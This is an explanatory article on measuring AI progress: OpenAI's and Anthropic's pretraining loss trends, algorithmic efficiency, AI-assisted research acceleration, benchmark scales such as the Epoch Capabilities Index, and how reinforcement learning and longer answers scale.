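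The evidence for a real acceleration in Anthropic's pretraining comes from the three internal models. Their loss fell by 0.013 between August and November, as much as the released models' loss fell over the longer period from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2. That is about 0.05 a year, twice the pace of 2023, but three points over three months are weak evidence. Even a steady pace takes more than adding compute at a constant rate, which would make the yearly falls shrink. Anthropic's have not shrunk overall, which is evidence against a plateau there too.

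### Whether the break is an artefact

Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from the measurement. There are several possible reasons for this worry, and they don't all lead to the same conclusion.

One is the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. OpenAI used a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and one of about 200,000 from GPT-4o onward. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this change. A larger vocabulary usually means fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to guess. If the new vocabulary split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4's 0.91 would become 0.958 on the new scale, and the true improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o would be about 0.054 rather than the 0.006 the chart shows. An uncorrected switch would have hidden progress in 2024, making the slow period look slower and the later speed-up more dramatic.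 It couldn't have produced the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had switched again, this time to shorter tokens.

Another possibility is that recent models have seen more code. If OpenAI trained its models on a larger share of code, their loss on code would fall even if they had become no better at predicting anything else. Ivanov tested this criticism in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He measured the losses of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models, from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture. All the text was newer than the models' training data. The three losses correlated strongly, and he concluded that the choice of code doesn't matter much.

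Ivanov's strong correlation helps, but it doesn't settle the case of OpenAI. Larger models tend to be better at every kind of text, so comparing models that differ more than a hundredfold in size produces a strong correlation by itself. OpenAI could still have shifted its own models toward code in 2026. Ivanov also found weaker correlations between some of the individual datasets in his mixtures, and OpenAI's test uses only one dataset, from a single company's codebase. OpenAI could answer the question directly with a second chart, on ordinary prose.

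OpenAI also admits that the held-out sample is small. Every model is tested on the same sample, so an unrepresentative one could make all of the losses too high or too low, but there is no obvious reason it would favour models made after February 2026.

Finally, developers can change the loss without making the finished model better or worse. Kaplan's examples, as 机器之心 reports, are how far the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining and extra training goals besides predicting the next token. Changing one of these between models could slightly raise or lower the loss. Mowshowitz doubts that the break is an artefact, and a fall of 0.14 between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra does seem too large for such details to explain. The exact ratio of seven is much less certain than the break itself.

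### More compute, or two years of delayed work

If the fall in loss is real, the obvious explanation is more training compute. A plot of loss against training compute would show whether this is right, but Raschka doesn't include one. GPT-4.5 allows a rough check. Suppose that it used ten times as much compute as GPT-4o, and that this lowered the loss by 0.028. At that rate, the further fall of 0.115 to GPT-6.2 Astra would take four more tenfold increases, or 10,000 times the compute, in less than two years. If GPT-4.5 used only three times as much compute as GPT-4o, the further fall would still take about 90 times the compute. That is more than the 70-fold increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took almost three years. OpenAI has probably been spending more on pretraining, but it would be surprising if extra compute alone explained most of the fall.

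In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) gives a less dramatic explanation than a sudden burst of invention. By this account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements that no large model used, and then it fixed its problems. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, close to the date of METR's break, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI also had far more chips by then than its last successful large run had needed, so it could increase the compute in several quick steps. The timing is at least possible, because gw estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model with the same pretraining, and outsiders usually estimate that the very largest runs take three to four months.

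gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, only that it is the default explanation, and that METR should have included it. The account has a testable consequence. A backlog can only be used once, so the loss should fall more slowly when OpenAI has worked through it. Averaged over the whole period from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by about 0.04 a year, and under gw's explanation a figure like that is a better guide to the future than 0.156.

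Pachocki expects the opposite. According to overfeed.news's summary of his post, OpenAI could see a similar "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. The internal model, at 0.732, shows that the fall had not ended by November 2026, but the model came too soon after GPT-6.2 Astra to indicate which forecast is right.

### How researchers separate better methods from more compute

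To credit part of a gain to better methods, a developer needs to know how the old methods would have done with the new budget. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes the natural calculation, using invented numbers:

1. In 2025 a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP.
2. In 2026 it trains a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and improved methods.
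3. It extends the scaling curve of the 2025 methods to see how much compute they would have needed to match the 2026 model. The answer is 10²⁶ FLOP.
4. It divides 10²⁶ by 3 × 10²⁵ and finds that the new methods are about 3.3 times as efficient.

The whole improvement is then equivalent to ten times the compute. Extra chips or longer training contributed a factor of 3, and better methods contributed a factor of 3.3. The third step is the weakest because it extrapolates a nearly flat curve.

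Outsiders don't have the companies' loss curves, so they use public benchmark results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale of ability and estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given point on it falls by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, better methods alone contribute the equivalent of a tenfold increase in compute about every 15 months.

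The estimate may be too high as a measure of pretraining methods. Benchmark scores also reflect RL and other later training. Newer models have had more chances to see the test questions, and developers tune them for the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain. All of this makes a given score seem to take less compute to reach than it would on a fresh test. The estimate also counts better data as a gain in efficiency, because a model trained on better-filtered text needs less compute to reach the same score.

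Anthropic's disclosures suggest that the gains are nonetheless very large. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the best available anywhere, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws paper with Kaplan, added that many took far less. Ord puts GPT-4's training compute at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so most Claude models more than three years later used less than five times as much.

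The two claims are consistent. If efficiency had improved sixfold a year for three years, or 216-fold in total, a 2026 training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would match a run of about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP using 2023 methods, about a thousand times GPT-4's compute. Kaplan didn't publish figures for individual models, so nobody outside Anthropic can calculate the efficiency gain from one Claude model to the next. The word "most" also allows for the largest models to be exceptions.

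Computing power still matters. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because Anthropic also uses it for experiments, generating training text and RL. A company finds better methods by running many trials, which use chips even if the final training run is modest. If chips became scarce, progress in methods would probably slow too, so compute and methods are less independent than the split between a factor of 3 for compute and 3.3 for methods suggests.

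### Methods that pay off only at large scale

Another problem with the split is that the same method can help a small model only a little and a large one a great deal. Davidson illustrates this, again with invented numbers, using mixture of experts, a design that divides a network into many parts and uses only a few of them for each token. It might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary network in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP, and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵.

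In this example, the advantage grows by about 30% with every tenfold increase in compute. Increasing compute tenfold with the new design therefore does as much as increasing it 13-fold with the old one. A method like this makes the curve steeper, whereas the efficiency gains Ord described lower the constant and leave the exponent unchanged. But a developer who discovers such a method gets most of the benefit only after increasing compute.

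In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that algorithmic efficiency had grown 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They removed the period's main innovations from small models and found that these explained less than a factor of ten. Other innovations, which they assessed from published studies, added less than another factor of ten. They then compared designs at several scales and found that most of the additional gain came from the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, to transformers. The loss of transformers falls faster as compute grows, so their advantage is modest in small models but very large when extrapolated to the largest ones. Including such effects of scale, Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold gain.

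Much of what people had called progress in algorithms therefore appeared only with extra compute. For small models, methods had improved far more slowly than the headline figure implied. The finding is extrapolated from small experiments and mainly concerns one very unusual design change in the 2010s. The gains from most of the other innovations tested depended little on scale. The finding doesn't show how much of the progress in 2026 depended on extra compute.

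Davidson is interested in the question because of a scenario called a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI methods faster and faster without any new chips. Many models of it use a ratio, *r*:

*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of the effort put into research

Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because each round of improvements is enough to produce a larger one, and fades if *r* is below 1. Estimates of *r* come from years when training compute was growing quickly. If some of the measured efficiency depended on that growth, *r* would be lower with a fixed number of chips.

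To correct for this, a company could train a model with its 2026 methods but only its 2025 budget. In Davidson's example, this smaller model uses 10²⁵ FLOP and the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match it, so the gain is 2.5-fold instead of 3.3-fold. Growth rates are usually measured on a logarithmic scale, so the smaller gain lowers *r* by about a quarter, for example from 1.2 to 0.9.

Davidson nevertheless thinks the correction is small in practice, because he guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, and compute doesn't grow much between measurements. If a method later pays off more at a larger scale, it is already part of the old methods' scaling curve, so the company credits the extra benefit to compute. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on his guess, and he asks AI companies to publish the data that would settle it. It also applies less well to estimates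 like that of Ho and colleagues, which compare models released years apart.

### AI assistance and the acceleration at Anthropic

AI models now do some of the research that produces better methods. If they have made that research much faster, efficiency gains could continue or even speed up, and a break like OpenAI's would be the start of further gains rather than a one-time gain from a backlog of improvements.

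The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which Anthropic provided access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It judged that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calls the redaction irresponsible for a company that says AI will soon double its pace of progress. Nathan Calvin, quoted by Mowshowitz, suspected that the redacted evidence included Anthropic's pretraining losses. Kaplan has since published those losses, but they show no obvious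 doubling of the pace among released models, so the strongest evidence must be either something else or about models Anthropic hasn't released.

The question has practical consequences because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if the cause is plausibly AI doing the research rather than, for example, faster growth in compute. Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A few days later, Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted passages, wrote that the company seemed to have crossed it already.

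Others accept that Anthropic sped up but doubt that AI assistance was the cause. A comment on METR's report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous writer's continuing page of short posts, measures each company's pace by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did not change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Each company sped up only once, and nobody credited the 2024 speed-up to AI assistance, since the models of the time were not good enough to help much. nostalgebraist therefore asks why the later speed-up shouldn't have the same cause as the earlier one, large-scale RL, which Anthropic adopted later.

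Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports that on three of four measures, reasoning models made a single jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The exception was a set of unusual programming tasks that recent RL had not targeted, although Epoch AI had little early data for it. The three measures that showed faster progress draw heavily on mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers and RL is easiest to apply.

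Anthropic's loss curve also fits nostalgebraist's reading fairly well. If the pretraining loss of released models, which RL doesn't affect, kept falling at roughly its earlier pace while their abilities grew twice as fast, the extra growth probably came from later stages of training. A speed-up caused by spending more compute on RL would fail Cotra's second condition for the threshold. AI assistance could still have played a part, since Claude could have been helping researchers improve the RL itself. Nostalgebraist's reading can't explain OpenAI's break in 2026, however, because it appeared in the pretraining loss, more than a year after the company scaled up RL.

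Under a third interpretation, the acceleration is smaller. The commenter dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models without the mid-sized Sonnet models. The remaining points fit a sudden jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. METR had considered and rejected a jump alone, but a jump combined with a moderate speed-up fits the data quite well. There are so few public data points that the result depends on which models are included.

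If Anthropic's speed-up came from adopting RL, its progress should now continue at a steady, faster rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If it came from AI assistance, each better model should speed up research further, and Cotra notes that simply extrapolating this compounding leads to superintelligence within a year. Anthropic's progress sped up only in late 2025, too recently to show whether its pace is steady or still rising.

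## How lower prediction error turns into performance on tasks

A developer can't tell from a model's loss which tasks the model can do. Mowshowitz reports that when OpenAI published its loss curve, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A benchmark score can stay near zero while the loss falls, then rise sharply. It can also rise a long way while the loss hardly changes.

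### Why smooth progress can look sudden

Suppose a task takes 50 steps and one wrong step ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%. If its accuracy per step rises to 99%, it completes the task 60.5% of the time, almost eight times as often.

| Accuracy per step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 50-step task |
|---|---|---|
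| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 7.7% |
| 97% | 74% | 22% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

On a benchmark of 50-step tasks, a model with 90% accuracy per step would score almost nothing, and a developer might conclude that it lacked the ability. Researchers call abilities that seem to appear suddenly "emergent". In this example, the ability seems to appear suddenly because the benchmark gives credit only for finished tasks. If it gave credit for each correct step, the score would rise gradually from 90% to 99.9% as the model improved.

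The same calculation works with loss. A step's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of getting it right, which is 0.051 at 95% and 0.010 at 99%. The chance of completing *n* steps is *e*^(−*n* × loss), so each fall of 0.01 in the loss per step multiplies the success rate by about 1.65 on a 50-step task and 7.4 on a 200-step task. At GPT-4's scale, a tenfold increase in compute should reduce loss by roughly a few hundredths, which could therefore greatly increase the success rate on long tasks.

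You can't put a published loss directly into this formula, though, because the loss is an average over all tokens. For many tokens, such as those in a variable name, several choices would work equally well, so a wrong prediction doesn't affect the user. Predictions of the few tokens that determine whether a program works may improve faster or slower than the average.

*Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a talk from the research group FAR.AI, uses the same basic model to study how long a task AI systems can complete. It defines the probability of success at each step given that the earlier steps went well enough, so the steps don't have to be independent. If that probability is the same at every step, a model with 95% accuracy per step completes about half of tasks with 13 or 14 steps, and one with 99% accuracy completes about half of tasks with 69 steps. Cutting the error rate to a fifth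 therefore makes the feasible task about five times as long.

Real tasks are often more forgiving, because a model can notice and fix a mistake. If the 95% model fixes half of its errors, its effective accuracy is 97.5% and its success rate on the 50-step task rises from 7.7% to 28%, even though its first attempts are no better. High reliability is still difficult, because completing 98% of 50-step tasks requires an effective accuracy of 99.96% per step.

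### Predicting scores from compute

A score that starts near zero, climbs steeply and levels off near 100% follows an S-shaped curve. The usual formula for such a curve is the logistic function, σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*t*)), which equals 12% when *t* is −2, 50% when *t* is 0 and 88% when *t* is 2.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used such curves to predict benchmark scores from pretraining compute without first predicting the loss. The curves estimate the score a developer can expect from a given compute budget after the usual later training. The researchers collected results for about 5,000 models, mostly from a public ranking of open-weight models, and tested about 2,400 more themselves.

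Models built with the same pretraining compute can have very different scores, depending on how well their developers trained them afterwards. Zhang and colleagues therefore fitted a line near the top of the range, intended to lie above 98% of the models at each level of compute. They avoided using the single best model because the data contain many outliers. The formula is

score = *y*₀ + *H* × σ(*a* + *b* × log₁₀ *C*)

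where *C* is the pretraining compute, *y*₀ is the lowest score on the curve, *H* is how far the score can rise above it, and *a* and *b* set where the climb happens and how steep it is. This table gives the scores they estimate to be attainable with 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of Ord's figure for GPT-4:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following precise instructions | 82.8% |
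| BBH | assorted difficult reasoning | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge of many subjects | 56.3% |
| MATH Level 5 | hard competition mathematics | 53.9% |
| MuSR | reasoning about long stories | 53.5% |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 42.4% |

To see whether the curves hold over time, the researchers divided the ranked models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted a curve to each period, and checked it against models from the next. On BBH, MMLU-Pro, MuSR and GPQA, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH Level 5, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, too many newer models scored above the earliest curve.

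This was a fairly easy test because the later periods were only three months long and the researchers checked only levels of compute that the earlier models had covered. A line that ignored compute missed the intended share by 3.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve, so knowing the compute helped somewhat. The newly tested models, released as late as March 2026, are better evidence. They mostly stayed under the old lines, and the main exceptions were again in mathematics.

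Zhang and colleagues estimate that, over the whole period, the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on the mathematics benchmark MATH Level 5, but only from 15% to 52% on the knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro. Part of each gain may come from training small models on more text, because the comparison fixed parameter count but not compute.

The researchers also compared finished models with base models. Base models were already close to the attainable score on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. The pretraining budget therefore seems to limit how much a model knows, while much of its skill at mathematics and following instructions comes from later training. Within months, a 2024 curve would have underestimated the mathematics scores attainable with a given amount of compute. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a new training method could raise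 the curve for any benchmark, so their curves describe what developers could do with the methods of the time.

### Joining benchmarks into one scale

Most benchmarks are useful for only one to three years, because models soon score near the top of them. The research group Epoch AI combines them into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) so that it can compare models that have no useful benchmark in common. It fits this formula to all the results at once:

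score = σ(*s* × (*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability (not compute), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *s* is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. Epoch AI reports that an early version used 1,123 results from 147 models on 39 benchmarks.

Suppose that *s* is 1 for two benchmarks, one easy and one hard. The oldest of three models scores 27% on the easy benchmark, which places it 1 unit below that benchmark's difficulty. The middle model scores 88% on the easy benchmark, 2 units above its difficulty, and 27% on the hard one. The newest scores 88% on the hard benchmark. Each model is therefore 3 units above the one before it, so Epoch AI can place the oldest and newest 6 units apart even though they were never tested on the same benchmark.

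The zero point and unit size of the *Epoch Capabilities Index* are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It includes only models with results on at least four benchmarks, and it refits everything as new results arrive, so old scores can shift slightly. Epoch AI also warns that developers can tune a model for particular benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues looked for one form of this in 90 models by checking whether those released after the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, did better on its problems than their results on an older test would predict. The difference was positive but not statistically significant.

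### How fast the index has risen

Epoch AI calculated that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. In a later analysis, it found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174 in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's newsletter that month. That is about 7 points, or half a year, ahead of a steady rise of 14 points a year starting from o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models. The record in June was 162, so it rose at about twice that rate over the next five months. Scores near the top are uncertain by roughly three points either way, and it would take several more models to establish a new trend.

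In April 2026, Epoch AI tested four measures for acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics results, and an index from WeirdML, the set of unusual programming tasks that showed no speed-up. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the data, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a specific date. It tested each curve by fitting it to the older models, predicting the next six months, then adding one more observation and repeating.

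For the three measures that had accelerated, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall. Several steadily accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures, so the test couldn't determine an exact growth rate. It also couldn't isolate the cause, because heavier use of RL, greater inference compute and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other. The three positive results aren't fully independent, since the ECI includes some of the same mathematics benchmarks. WeirdML was the exception, possibly because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

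### How a benchmark stops measuring progress

A benchmark can quickly stop being useful. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, the best model scored about 5% at launch in July 2025. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that AI had not yet solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

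GPT-6 Astra scores 97.6%, so the next model can gain at most 2.4 points. On the logistic curve, an improvement big enough to take a model from 50% to 88% would take GPT-6 Astra from 97.6% to 99.7%, or about one more problem in fifty. Someone who watched only this benchmark would see rapid progress for 14 months and then almost none, but the slowdown would occur entirely because scores cannot exceed 100%.

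Older tests have the same problem. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4 scored 92% and the much smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 91%, but their ECI scores were about 126 and 120. Harder benchmarks can show the difference between models again, as long as people can keep writing them. In a November METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities models need for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

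### Where loss and capability part

Raschka finds it fascinating how well loss still correlates with the performance people notice in practice. Over several years the two do move together. Between individual models they can differ enormously, as these OpenAI models show:

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 129 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 138 |
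| GPT-5.5 | about the same as GPT-4.5 | 159 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but their ECI scores differ by 18 points, more than a year of progress at the recent pace. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 9 points lower. These differences come mostly from what happened after pretraining. According to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), Kaplan wrote that large-scale RL had brought big gains on the ECI with almost no change in loss. Kaplan still considers loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

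The reverse happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss suddenly began falling much faster but METR found no matching break in the ECI or its own METR Capability Index. Kinniment, Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation in a research note on 5 December. Techkoll reports that they think models differ in how effectively they use many output tokens as well as in how well they predict a single one. Both indices let models write at length before answering, so a model can improve on them by getting better at either. The balance between the two has changed over time in OpenAI's models.

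On this account, OpenAI's scores rose in 2024 and 2025 mainly because its models learned to make better use of long answers, and in 2026 some of the gains came from better prediction instead. That fits the table above, but it would be quite a coincidence if the indices continued at an unchanged pace because gains from long answers slowed at about the time the loss began falling faster. METR describes notes like this one as unfinished and less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. Researchers could test the idea by giving old and new models the same problems with very little room to reason. If the note is right, the trend in those scores should break in early 2026.

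### Whether the units mean anything

Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise in the ECI from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but acknowledges that other things people care about may not increase evenly with the index. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units, so nobody can really say how large an advance was or whether progress is speeding up.

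Lewis uses exams to illustrate the problem. If you get 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and a friend gets 4, you are probably better at mathematics, but it doesn't follow that you are 50% better. To measure how much better you are, the marks would have to track success on such questions almost perfectly, and success on the questions would have to be almost the same thing as mathematical ability. Running is one of the rare cases where both conditions hold, because someone who takes twice as long to run 100 metres is about half as fast.

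The loss has well-defined units, but Lewis compares it to reaction time, which correlates with human intelligence even though someone who reacts twice as fast isn't twice as clever. The ECI's units come from the logistic curve, which Epoch AI assumed rather than discovered. Other curves can fit the same scores equally well and would space the models differently. Lewis accepts that changing the curve alone would leave the broad picture much the same.

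METR's time horizon is measured in hours of human work, but hours aren't a suitable unit of ability either. METR estimates the horizon at 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. If each minute counted equally, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests using the logarithm instead, since the time people need for a task seems to grow exponentially with its difficulty. The time horizon and the ECI then show nearly the same trend. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon, so a steady gain of 14 ECI points a year corresponds to a roughly sevenfold increase in the time horizon each year.

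Lewis also suspects that the acceleration of 2024 is partly an artefact. Many new benchmarks appeared around then, focused on mathematics, code and multi-step reasoning, and they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. METR's time horizon combines several sets of tasks, and its progress also speeds up near the point where it switches from the shortest tasks to longer ones. If long tasks are chains of short ones, they magnify small differences in accuracy, as in the 50-step example. The two measures might therefore agree because they share the same distortion. WeirdML, a single benchmark that doesn't combine sets of tasks in this way, had not accelerated. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive.

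This objection doesn't affect findings that depend only on which model is better, such as o3 outperforming GPT-4.5 despite having a higher loss. It also doesn't affect comparisons of how long two companies took to cover the same range of the scale, however much improvement that range represents. On Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI took eight and a half months to go from 150 to about 162, and Anthropic later took six and a half.

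Epoch AI's comparison of 14 points a year with 6 is weaker. The best models without reasoning training rose from 126 to 138, while the reasoning models rose from 137 to 162. These ranges hardly overlap, so the comparison holds only if a point is worth the same in both, which Lewis disputes.

Sudden changes of pace depend less on the choice of scale than gradual ones do. Stretching a scale smoothly multiplies the pace just before and just after a given date by the same factor, so a pace that doubled on the old scale also doubles on the new one. Only a kink in the scale can create or hide a sudden change. METR's puzzle therefore remains whatever the units are. If capability depended smoothly on loss alone, a sudden sevenfold change in the pace at which OpenAI's loss fell should have produced an equally large change in the pace at which its models' scores rose.

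A kink in the scale should also affect every company at the same score, but the two speed-ups that nostalgebraist compares came at different scores, around 130 to 140 for OpenAI and nearly 150 for Anthropic. This is evidence that at least one of the speed-ups was real. However, the data are sparse, and benchmarks tilted toward reasoning could have favoured whichever company trained its models for reasoning first.

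Lewis suggests that money may be the least bad measure of what AI can do. The Remote Labor Index is closer to a monetary measure than the ECI is, because it tracks how often AI agents complete paid freelance projects to a professional standard.

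## Compute spent on reinforcement learning and on longer answers

OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly fell in the two years after GPT-4, yet its models' scores rose quickly. Most of that rise came from reinforcement learning (RL) after pretraining and from letting the models write longer answers. Each has its own scaling curve. In October 2025, Ord concluded from OpenAI's charts that the curve for RL is so flat that companies would soon be unable to afford much more RL.

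### How RL on checkable tasks works

RL is easiest to apply where software can check the result, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that has to pass tests. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical set-up. Slightly simplified, one training step goes like this:

1. The software picks 48 mathematics problems, and the model writes 16 separate attempts at each. An attempt has room for about 12,000 tokens of reasoning and 2,000 of final solution.
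2. A checking program looks only at the final answer. A right answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1.
3. The software subtracts the problem's average score from each attempt's score. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is −0.5, so each right attempt ends up with +1.5 and each wrong one with −0.5.
4. The software adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the attempts with positive numbers more likely and the tokens in the others less likely.

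If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. RL therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time. The base model has to be fairly good before RL can start, and the developer has to keep finding harder problems as the model improves. Khatri and colleagues leave problems with all right or all wrong attempts out of that training step, and permanently drop any problem that the model solves at least 90% of the time.

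### At most one bit per attempt

A right-or-wrong result carries the most information, one bit, when the model succeeds half the time. The average falls to 0.47 bits at a 10% success rate and 0.08 bits at 1%.

In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token. Chinchilla's loss of about 1.95 nats per token equals 2.8 bits, so 14,000 tokens of text contain about 39,000 bits, while an RL attempt of the same length yields at most one bit. Ord estimates that RL gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute.

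The comparison exaggerates the disadvantage, because most of the information in text is wording that no model could learn to predict. But even the part of Chinchilla's loss that a better model could remove comes to about 3,000 bits over 14,000 tokens. A bit that shows whether a solution works may also be far more useful to users than one about how a forum comment is phrased.

Generating the attempts also takes a lot of compute. In Khatri and colleagues' standard runs, 64 of the 80 chips generated attempts and the other 16 updated the model. A developer can get more information from each attempt by scoring the intermediate steps as well, but *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go* (2026) points out that a model that does this scoring also uses compute.

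### What longer answers and repeated attempts buy

A model that reasons for longer can work through more steps, check them and try another approach when one fails. Repeated sampling helps by giving the model more chances to reach a right answer. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 10%, 16 attempts include a right answer 81% of the time.

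Generating 16 answers to a question is of little use, even if one of them is right, unless something can pick out the right one. A program that checks proofs or runs tests can do that. Without such a check, the software can return the most common answer, but this works only if the model's wrong answers vary enough that none is more common than the right one. If the model gives the right answer 10% of the time and the same wrong answer 30% of the time, more attempts make the software more likely to return the wrong one. A long chain of reasoning has a similar weakness, since the model must detect that an approach has failed before it can switch to a better one.

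The formula also requires the success rate on each problem, because an average can mislead. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters on BoxNet, a planning task. The base model was right on 3.8% of single attempts and solved 34% of the problems within 1,024 attempts. With a 3.8% chance on every problem, it would have solved practically all of them within 1,024 attempts, so its chance on most of them must have been close to zero.

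### Ord's estimate

Ord made his estimate in *How well does RL scale*. He started from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. They show o1's accuracy on AIME problems, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but Ord could see that both axes were logarithmic and covered a factor of about 100. His argument runs as follows:

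1. Multiplying inference compute by 100 raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%. Ord found similar gains for Anthropic's first reasoning model, and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles.
2. Multiplying RL compute by 100 raised accuracy only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much RL compute.
3. A later OpenAI chart, from the launch of o3, roughly agrees. Over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute, accuracy rose from about 26% to 88%.
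4. RL therefore needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference does for the same gain.
5. Earlier estimates, by Jones in 2021 and by Epoch AI, suggest that 100 times more training compute brings about the same gain as 1,000 times more inference compute.
6. A factor of 1,000 is three tenfold increases, so RL needs six, or a factor of a million.

Pretraining compute grew about 100-fold with each new GPT generation up to GPT-4. By this estimate, RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to produce another generation's worth of improvement.

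Ord also compared finished models. o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to do equally well, and o3 had about ten times as much RL compute as o1, which fits his rate. o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5, but Ord doesn't know GPT-5's RL compute and infers a tenfold increase from the pattern itself, so the comparison with GPT-5 is not an independent test.

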